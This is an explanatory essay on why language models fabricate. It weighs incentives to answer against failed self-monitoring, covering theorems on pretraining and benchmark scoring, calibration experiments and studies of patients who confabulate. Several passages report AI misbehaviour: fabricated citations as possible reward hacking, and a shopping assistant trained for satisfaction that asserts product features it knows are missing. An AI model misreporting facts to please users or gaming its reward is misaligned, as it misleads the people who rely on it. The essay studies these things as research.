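# Why language models fabricate: rewards for answering or failure to monitor what they recall

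## The two explanations and what would tell them apart

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state specific, plausible falsehoods as fact. The machine-learning literature usually calls these fabrications "hallucinations". Researchers disagree about why a model fabricates when it could say that it does not know. One explanation is that training and testing reward answering over admitting ignorance. The other is that the model fails to check whether it recalled its answer or made it up.

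In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The Production Guild of Great Britain is one body that uses the initials. None of the chatbots abstained (declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know") or asked for context.

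A preprint of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reports a case that is harder to dismiss. When asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told to reply only if it knew, DeepSeek's model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Together, the dates show that the model was guessing. The dispute is over whether anything inside the model registers that it is guessing and, if so, why it answered anyway.

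### Where a model's facts come from

A model picks up its facts in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers run a very large amount of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next word well. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. The finished model does not keep the text, so any facts it retains are in the parameters. Producing a fact without looking it up is called recall. The PGGB answers were failed attempts at recall, since the chatbots did not search the web.

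Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences between replies, or from a second model that imitates those preferences.

No model's parameters hold every fact, and both explanations assume this. A missing fact explains why a model cannot give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. The fact is also not always missing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist however the question is worded from errors on questions that the same model answers correctly in another wording. In the second case, the parameters contain the fact, but the model failed to recall it.

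### Rewards for answering

People who blame incentives may mean any of three things by the word.

One is the next-word objective of pretraining. In ordinary text, a date follows the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A model that has learned this pattern but never saw the date will still complete the sentence with a date. OpenAI's post for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the pet's birthday. No algorithm could learn to do this, because there is no pattern to learn. Spelling does follow patterns, which is why large models rarely misspell words. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining creates pressure towards error even if the training text contains no errors and many abstentions.

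Others mean the reward in post-training. Naboulsi (2026) makes this case for scholarly references in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* A made-up citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up, and looking it up takes work. If most evaluators skip that step, the model learns from the reward to produce text that looks like a citation, whether or not the source exists.

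Developers also select models by benchmark score, and most benchmarks count only right answers. A guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while an abstention has none, and Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring. OpenAI's post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher despite making almost three times as many errors. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause fabrication. They influence it through developers, who use the scores to choose data, algorithms and the model to release.

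In its strongest form, the incentive explanation is that the model could often have abstained in the right places, but its makers never made abstaining worthwhile. OpenAI also argues that recognizing its limits can be easier for a model than answering correctly. A small model that can't read Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori. A model that can read a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, but even that takes much less computation than getting the answer right.

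### Failure to monitor

Monitoring means judging whether a candidate answer is likely to be right. It too can fail in more than one way.

The most extreme claim is that models have no signal of their own ignorance. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that they "lack metacognition entirely", where metacognition means assessing and controlling one's own thinking. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from the philosophy of science between generating a hypothesis and testing it, and argue that models only generate. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI systems, attributes the problem to missing records, since a person may remember where they read something but a model's parameters do not record the source. These arguments are based on how models work, but experiments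 that read a model's internal state have since found signals that the first claim rules out.

A more defensible claim is that a signal exists but is misleading. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for this in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* by distinguishing calibration from discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so a calibrated model is right on 60% of the answers it gives at 60% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

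Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues find published values of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They then simulate a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and reduce its error rate to 5% by having it abstain. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 it still discards about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only from about 0.95. The exact percentages depend on the shape of the simulated scores, since two models with the same AUROC can differ at the chosen confidence threshold. Still, the simulation shows why a signal with a seemingly good AUROC may be too weak to act on.

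Two papers give reasons why the signal might mislead. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model reviews its output with the same parameters that wrote it, so the review has the same blind spots. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, show that the signal can also lag behind what the model has learned. The feeling of knowing is the judgement that one can answer a question, made before or apart from giving the answer. When they taught new facts to seven models, accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the models' judgements about whether they could answer fell in six. In the worst case, a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, almost to chance.

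The remaining possibility is that a good signal exists but the model does not use it. The 2026 survey *Metacognition in LLMs* notes that researchers often blame poor metacognition for gaps between a model's internal uncertainty and the confidence of its wording. Yona and colleagues discuss a related view that models represent truth internally but current methods are too crude to extract it. They doubt that this holds for the many rare facts on which models fabricate most.

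### Confidence and threshold

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step model of answering that we can use to state both explanations. The language model first forms a candidate answer and a confidence in it, C. It then compares C with a threshold, T, and answers if C is above T or abstains otherwise.

A scoring rule implies a best threshold. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. Answering with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

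p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty the best threshold is 0, so one should answer everything. A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues call a test question an open rubric when it states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will score, so that the test-taker can set its threshold to suit.

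In practice, models shift gradually from abstaining to answering as their confidence rises. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a thousand multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They estimated its threshold, the confidence at which it abstained half the time, at about 77%. On their fitted curve, the model would still abstain on roughly a quarter of questions at 97% confidence. The 77% threshold is fairly cautious, partly because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Abstention rates across the four models in the study ranged from 27% to 82%. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that the models weigh errors and needless abstentions differently, and leave open whether training objectives or human feedback set those weights.

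An invented example shows why C and T need separate treatment. Two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if they answered them all. Model A is confident on 54 of the questions it would get right and 4 of those it would get wrong, but it answers all 100. Model B is also confident on 54 of the questions it would get right, but on 36 of those it would get wrong, and it answers only when confident.

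| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, answering everything | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Model B, answering only when confident | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| Model A, answering only when confident | 54 | 4 | 42 |

A and B look similar from their error counts, 40 and 36. If both answered only when confident, A would drop to 4 errors and lose 6 right answers, while B would stay at 36 errors because it already follows that rule. A's problem is a low T, which a reward for answering would produce. B's problem is a monitoring fault in C, which no choice of threshold can fix. B is confident on 90% of the questions it would get right and on 90% of those it would get wrong, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, compared with A's 0.9.

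Whether caution improves a model's score also depends on the scoring. When A becomes careful, its score falls from 60 points to 54 on plain accuracy but rises from 20 to 50 with an error penalty of 1. B scores 18 under that penalty and would score 20 by answering everything. With a penalty of 3, B's best policy is never to answer.

### What each explanation predicts

Three kinds of experiment can help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers can tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer and see which questions it then declines. They can also study the model's internal activations using probes or steering. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as likely correctness, from the activations, while steering adds a chosen direction to them to see how behaviour changes. Finally, researchers can retrain the model with a different reward.

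| | Low threshold | Confidence absent or misleading | Good signal, not connected to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated error penalty | Errors fall sharply and most right answers remain | Any extra abstentions remove right and wrong answers at similar rates | Little change, or abstentions unrelated to the signal |
| Internal signals | A probe separates right from wrong, and steering confidence changes abstention | A probe does little better than chance | A probe separates right from wrong, but the signal does not predict abstention |
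| Changed reward | Abstention rises, mainly on questions the model would get wrong | Abstention rises, but the attempted answers are no more accurate | Abstention becomes selective once training makes the connection |

A rise in abstention settles little by itself, because Model B can abstain more too. One has to look at which answers disappear.

Each test can also mislead. A model may ignore a stated penalty because of how the prompt is worded. The instructions that Kumaran and colleagues used with GPT-4o produced almost no abstentions in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, but most of the twenty paraphrases they then tried worked. A successful change of reward is also ambiguous, because training can create a signal that was not there before. When Fu and colleagues trained their seven models directly on judging whether they could answer, AUROC rose in all of them. An experimenter therefore has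 to measure discrimination before and after training to attribute the success to a change in threshold.

Naboulsi tried to separate incentives from inability without retraining any models. He put 900 questions to twelve openly available checkpoints, which are saved versions of models at different stages of training. Some questions asked for well-known works, some for real but obscure ones, and the rest for works that do not exist. He reasoned that if models fabricate only because they cannot retrieve a reference, they should behave the same way on obscure and non-existent works. If they fabricate because it is rewarded, their behavior should differ, because the honest reply is different in each case. Post-training raised the overall rate of fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%, and asking for citations raised it sharply in post-trained models but not in base models, which have only been pretrained.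 He had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. He concludes "possibly, but not proven", because plain instruction-following could explain the same results, and only an experiment that changes the reward could show that the reward is the cause. His comparison also does not test monitoring, since a model that cannot retrieve a reference might still detect that it cannot.

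### Why both can be true

The incentive explanation concerns a cause in training, while the monitoring explanation concerns a mechanism that operates as the model answers. A complete account could need both, just as an account of a car crash might include both the driver's bonus for early delivery and the brake failure.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that pretrained models have well-calibrated uncertainty and that post-training degrades it. If so, a reward for answering would damage C as well as lower T. Weak monitoring could also create the incentive to answer. When a model is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, avoiding each error means withholding many right answers, so developers who want a useful product have good reason to let the model answer.

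The two explanations mainly disagree about how to interpret a signal that exists but goes unused. On the incentive account, this is Model A, which had the information but was never rewarded in training for acting on it. On the monitoring account, a check that never affects the answer has failed, even if a probe can read the signal. Neuropsychologists have a similar dispute about patients who confabulate, meaning they give false memory reports without intent to deceive, typically after brain damage. On ordinary questions, a threshold near zero and a disconnected signal produce the same behavior, because the model answers everything either way. A stated penalty for wrong answers can distinguish them. If C is connected and T is merely low, raising the penalty should make the model abstain first on the questions where C is lowest. If C is disconnected, the abstentions will not follow C, however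 well a probe reads it.

Some writers reject the idea of a failed check and say that models are indifferent to truth, or that they produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech made without regard to whether it is true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) blames human feedback, which rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure indifference as one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. A score near 1 means that the model's assertions have little relation to its beliefs. They tested a shopping assistant before and after training it for user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases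 before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the model less committed to reporting the truth, more than it made the model confused about it. Indifference in this sense is again a failure to use a signal the model has, here caused by a reward. But the product data was in the prompt, and misreporting information in the prompt may have little in common with being unable to tell recall from invention.

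## What the mathematics of training and scoring proves

The mathematical case for blaming incentives comes from Kalai and colleagues, who posted a preprint in September 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. They show that a pretrained model that fits its training text well must make some errors, even if the text contains none. They also show that under right-or-wrong grading, the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, though the *Nature* article also contains experiments.

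### Judging text and generating it

A proof that pretraining causes errors cannot cover every model, because some models never err. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only repeats documents from an error-free training set. Both are poor language models, though, because pretraining aims to give every text roughly the probability it has in the source of the training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore needed a result about models that come close to that goal.

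Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the easier job of judging it. They divide all the plausible texts on a subject into a valid set, V, and an erroneous set, E. Their "is-it-valid" problem is to label each text in a test as valid or erroneous. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can be used to label the texts because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and erroneous otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of items that this rule labels wrongly.

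Theorem 1 connects that rate to the share of errors in what the model writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output lies above the 1/|E| cutoff and how often text from the training source does.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An erroneous text that the rule accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the errors share half of the test equally. But the model writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|, so its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test. Now suppose the rule rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training source. A calibrated model must also produce texts below the cutoff 30% of the time. Each valid text below the cutoff has a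 probability of at most 1/|E|, so if |V| is much smaller than |E|, valid texts can account for very little of that 30%, and the rest must be errors.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and an abstention, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The example uses three invented models and a group of people whose birthdays never appeared in training. The training source for the first two models always answers questions about these birthdays with a date, while the source for the third abstains half the time.

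| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a date at random | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always abstains | 50% | 100% | None | 0% |
| Abstains half the time, otherwise picks a date at random | 25% | 0 | 49.5% | 49.9% |

The model that always abstains avoids error by being as miscalibrated as possible, because its training source never abstains. The last row shows why adding abstentions to the training text is not enough. A calibrated model abstains as often as the source does, but the source's abstentions are unrelated to which birthdays the model has seen.

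The bound is therefore informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the model gives real text higher probability. If the model gave too little or too much total probability to the texts above the cutoff, scaling their probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. At a minimum of the loss, neither change helps, so δ is zero. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards. Still, a small δ is a weak form of calibration, because it requires agreement with the training source at only one cutoff. Even a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

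### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because a model cannot work them out from other facts. For these, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that they can calculate largely from the training data. They call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in that data. If singletons make up a share s of N training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

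error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact minimum depends on the amount of data, and for a calibrated model it is about 19% with a billion examples but under 8% with a million. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 80 of 100 birthday statements concern five celebrities and the other 20 each concern a different person, the share is 20%, although 20 of the 25 people appear only once.

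Singletons indicate how much is missing. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on counting species. If a fifth of a naturalist's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. In the same way, the share of singletons estimates how often someone will ask for a birthday the model has never seen.

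It remains to show that a model cannot do well on unseen birthdays. Kalai and colleagues point out that the result of training cannot depend on answers that were not in the data, so we can imagine drawing the unseen birthdays at random after training has finished. The labels already implied by the model's probabilities will then be wrong half the time on average, and by Theorem 1 a misclassification rate of a half means an error rate close to 100% on those questions.

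Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above s, so the bound is close to the best possible. This model memorizes every answer in its training data, including the singletons, so it errs only on questions whose answers it never saw. On those, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks a response at random.

Kalai and Vempala proved the first bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Their bound has the same form, the share of facts that appear once in the training data minus miscalibration, but it does not cover questions or abstentions.

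Models are notorious for inventing references, which the singleton bound does not explain. Books and articles usually appear many times in training data, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other works' reference lists, so the bound predicts few errors about them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. The preprint gives a clearer example of a model unsuited to its task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one.

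### Experiments on the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 version of the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before. Each fact was a film record of six items, such as the actor, director and year, and each model trained on 10,000 records. As the share of facts that appeared once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a final figure so far below 100% because miscalibration also increased.

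They then fine-tuned four small, older neural models on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. To raise miscalibration alone, they repeated part of the training data. In T5-Small, with about 28% of facts seen once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition reduced false statements by 8% to 10% when it came early in training but increased them when it came late.

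These results support the predicted relationship between fabrication, rare facts and calibration, at least in small models. They are less informative about abstention, which the 2024 theorem does not cover. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by steering the model's output towards the facts it has learned best. That helps when the prompt leaves the subject open, but does little when a user asks about a particular person. On such questions, T5-Small's accuracy stayed about level after the repetition, whereas it kept improving slowly under ordinary training. The journal lists two reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala.

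### Whether the pretraining result is about monitoring

The central quantity in Theorem 1 measures failure to tell valid statements from invalid ones. This failure is closer to a limit on monitoring than to an effect of incentives, because no reward could help a model identify a birthday absent from its training data.

But the theorem does not show that the model is unable to detect its own ignorance. If the training source always answers with a date, the calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct gives the right date a probability of 1 for a birthday it has seen, and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 for one it has not. Its confidence therefore separates its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. It fabricates because it reproduces the training source's habit of answering with a date. In terms of the two-step model of answering,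 its confidence C is excellent, but pretraining gave it no threshold T to compare C with.

The AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collected show that real models discriminate far less well. One reason may be that they cannot memorize everything they see.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study that limit on its own. They remove the problem of unseen facts by assuming a closed world, in which every statement outside a finite list of known facts counts as false. Training also favors caution, because the model learns from correctly labeled true and false statements and loses points for confidence in a false one. The facts are random, so the model has to memorize them, but its memory is limited.

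Guo and Li prove that, under the standard loss for probability estimates, the best policy for a model short of memory is to give every true statement the same high confidence, give a fraction q of the false statements that confidence too, and give the remaining false statements zero. Forgetting some facts is not the best policy, nor is becoming less sure of all of them. Under the best policy, no confidence threshold can remove the fabrications, because any cutoff that rejects them also rejects all the facts.

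The fraction q depends only on memory, because storing the facts takes at least log₂(1/q) bits for each one. As a rough illustration, four bits per birthday would give a q of 1/16, so about 23 of the 364 wrong dates would look as likely as the right one. Reducing that to a single wrong date takes about 8.5 bits, about as many as storing the date itself.

Guo and Li tested the theorem's prediction by training small networks to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, the networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. Guo and Li then fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 identification numbers or book numbers. The model stored 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made.

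This is a better argument for a monitoring limit than Theorem 1, because the fault is in C and persists when the training reward is correct. But the argument is still idealized. Most knowledge has some structure that a model can exploit, and the relevant memory is whatever the model devotes to a given set of facts, which can increase with further training on those facts. Guo and Li also note that the limit disappears if the model can look things up.

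### Why a guess beats an abstention

The scoring result needs much less mathematics. A right-or-wrong grader gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one or an abstention. The test-taker knows that a correct response exists but not which one it is. If the number of possible responses is finite, at least one must have some chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than the zero for abstaining. This holds for any beliefs about which response is correct, however uncertain.

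The argument fails only when the answer key counts "I don't know" as correct. The Bias Benchmark for QA does this on many questions, such as which of two people seen running from a bombing planted the bomb. The preprint points out that the argument still holds when models have a search engine, because right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

A penalty of L points per error raises the confidence above which answering is worthwhile from zero to L/(1 + L). Someone who is 80% sure should answer when the penalty is 3, for an expected gain of 0.2 points, but should abstain when it is 9, because answering would then lose 1 point on average. The preprint mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 instead of 3. An examiner can create the same incentive as a penalty of 3 by awarding 0.75 points for an abstention instead of deducting points for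 errors.

None of this is new, and Kalai and colleagues credit C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* analysed when a recognition system should decline to classify an input. Some university entrance exams have also deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, and doing so in the main benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests. They tried stating the penalty with four frontier models. They accept that this makes a test less realistic, since users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

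Their case for changing the main benchmarks rests on a survey of ten that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a partly invented answer.

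Humanity's Last Exam also reports the gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this cannot replace a measure of fabrication. A model that always answered wrongly and always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

The survey covers only ten benchmarks, and several of them test mathematics, coding or instruction following. These tasks require little recall of obscure facts, so they are weak evidence about the pressures that affect whether a model gives an answer when asked for someone's birthday.

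### From benchmark scores to models

The scoring result helps explain fabrication only if benchmark scores influence developers' choices and so shape the models people use. This is plausible, since Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and several OpenAI announcements reported results on the benchmarks in the survey. Kalai and colleagues also found that a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree, lowered ordinary accuracy in all four frontier models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

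But they do not document a case in which a developer rejected such a method for that reason, and some of their own examples suggest that developers care about other things. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scores below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, ranks a wrong answer below no answer. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that subtracts a point for each error. The premise is therefore better supported as an account of one pressure among several than as the main reason fabrication persists. Experiments that change the reward are a more direct test of it.

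Even if the premise is true, the scoring result cannot show what kind of model right-or-wrong grading has produced. Under that grading, the hypothetical Models A and B both do best by answering everything, and both score 60, although only A's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The proof applies to both because it assumes nothing about how good the test-taker's beliefs are. The threshold formula, by contrast, relies on an accurate estimate of p to give the right policy, and a model with misleading confidence doesn't have one.

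### Criticisms and replies

Naboulsi makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of fabrication but analyse the training objective without separating the two by experiment. He regards his own study of citations as a complement to their theory, not a correction. The criticism matters because the *Nature* article concludes that fabrication is an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". The proofs show that the incentives exist but do not rule out such a deficiency.

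Yona and colleagues suspect that models discriminate too poorly between their right and wrong answers to avoid errors without giving up many right answers. They cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess misbehaviour. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training did not carry over to fabrications. Yona and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally.

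On this view, developers let models guess mainly because abstaining would lose some correct answers, regardless of how leaderboards score responses. If so, new scoring rules would make models abstain more often but would not make them better at choosing which answers to withhold.

OpenAI's replies address a stronger claim, made by several theorists, that fabrication is inevitable because no computable model can avoid all false statements. The company's post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, answers that a model can always abstain when uncertain. The preprint describes a program that never fabricates, which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This refutes strict inevitability, but it does not answer Yona and colleagues, whose objection is about the right answers a model must give up to avoid errors. A model that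 abstains when uncertain keeps its right answers only if it is uncertain about the wrong ones instead, and whether models meet that condition is in dispute.

Yona and colleagues' evidence does not rule out that models could learn to abstain selectively, declining mainly the questions they would get wrong. They plot leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of short factual questions. Most models answer nearly every question and make many errors, and the few with low error rates abstain often and give fewer correct answers. No model combines wide knowledge with few errors, which Yona and colleagues take as a sign that models cannot tell their correct answers from their errors well enough. But if developers have had little reason to train for selective abstention, that combination would be missing even if models were capable of it.

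## Patients who confabulate

Neuropsychologists have argued for more than a century over two explanations much like rewards for answering and failed monitoring. Some hold that patients with damaged memories invent events because admitting a gap would embarrass them. Others hold that these patients cannot tell a false memory from a true one, so they have no reason to hold back. Studies of these patients examine how reliable their confidence is, which the proofs about scoring do not address because they apply whether or not a test-taker's confidence is reliable.

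### The syndrome

While waiting for a brain scan, a man whom researchers call MG told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, use the case to show that confabulations are usually plausible. In their group's studies, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre. Most often, patients mistook a habit or routine for a particular event. They made such mistakes about the present and future as well as the past, for example expecting to go to work the next day when they no longer had a job.

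The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff first described the syndrome in the nineteenth century, in patients who included malnourished alcoholics. Today doctors report it most often after head injuries, encephalitis and ruptured aneurysms of the anterior communicating artery, which lies beneath the frontal lobes. It is uncommon even among people with brain injuries. For *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) recruited patients at a Spanish hospital whose neuropsychology service treated about 500 people over two years. Only 24 of them had confabulated spontaneously for at least three months.

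Clinicians divide confabulations into provoked ones, which come in reply to a question or a memory test, and spontaneous ones, which patients produce unprompted. The division is hard to apply because examiners can never be sure they didn't prompt the patient. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996) therefore counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a confabulation. To measure provoked confabulation, they counted the words patients wrongly added when recalling a list. Healthy people add about one over the whole test.

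Six of Schnider and colleagues' 16 patients, all with severe amnesia, met the criterion for spontaneous confabulation. One, a 58-year-old woman, packed her suitcase one morning and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to feed her little boy, though all her children were adults. Yet she added no false words when recalling the word list. A 42-year-old woman with amnesia after a car accident added 37, but she never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief. The researchers concluded that spontaneous confabulation and adding false words in recall are separate disorders rather than milder and more severe forms of the same one.

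The same laboratory later found that "provoked" confabulation also covers two different things, false words in list recall and false answers to questions. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) studied 29 amnesic patients and found no significant correlation between the two. False answers are closer to what a chatbot does when it fabricates, so the evidence from questionnaires is more relevant here than the evidence from word lists.

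### Filling gaps to avoid embarrassment

In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described patients who seemed to confabulate in conversation to cover a gap in memory. Later writers called these "confabulations out of embarrassment", and as late as 1994 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defined confabulation in terms of filling gaps. In the two-step model of answering, such a patient has a low threshold T because declining to answer is embarrassing. The patient should then answer all kinds of questions, including ones nobody could answer.

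In 1977, Mercer and colleagues tested whether patients confabulate to hide gaps in their memory. They asked questions so hard that most healthy people would say "I don't know". In a second session, the examiner repeated the questions to which a patient had given that reply, but told the patient that they had answered before and that the examiner had forgotten to write the answer down. If patients confabulate to hide gaps, those who confabulated more should have answered more of these questions. But the number of questions they answered did not correlate with how much they confabulated.

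Mercer and colleagues had to assume that the patients really didn't know the answers. Schnider and colleagues didn't need that assumption, because they asked about things that do not exist. They mixed 15 questions about real things, such as "Who is Prince Charles?", with 15 about invented ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?". Fifteen of their 16 patients took the test. The confabulators showed no increased tendency to answer the questions about invented things.

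Nahum and colleagues repeated the test and published each patient's score. Twenty of the 25 patients who took it explained none of the invented items, including four of the seven who acted on their confabulations. A second questionnaire, by Gianfranco Dalla Barba, also includes questions to which the right reply is "I don't know", such as what the patient did on a particular day decades ago. All 19 patients who took it confabulated at least once, but on the "I don't know" questions they usually abstained, as healthy people would, and confabulated too rarely for Nahum and colleagues to analyse those questions separately.

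Not all confabulators do. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a man, C, who confabulated unusually often on "I don't know" questions about his own past, as an earlier patient had. Nahum and colleagues also report some support for the gap-filling account. Patients who explained more of the invented items gave more false answers on Dalla Barba's questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. But this result depends heavily on one man, who had the highest score on both questionnaires. Among the other 14 patients with both scores, the correlation is about 0.30, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a group that small.

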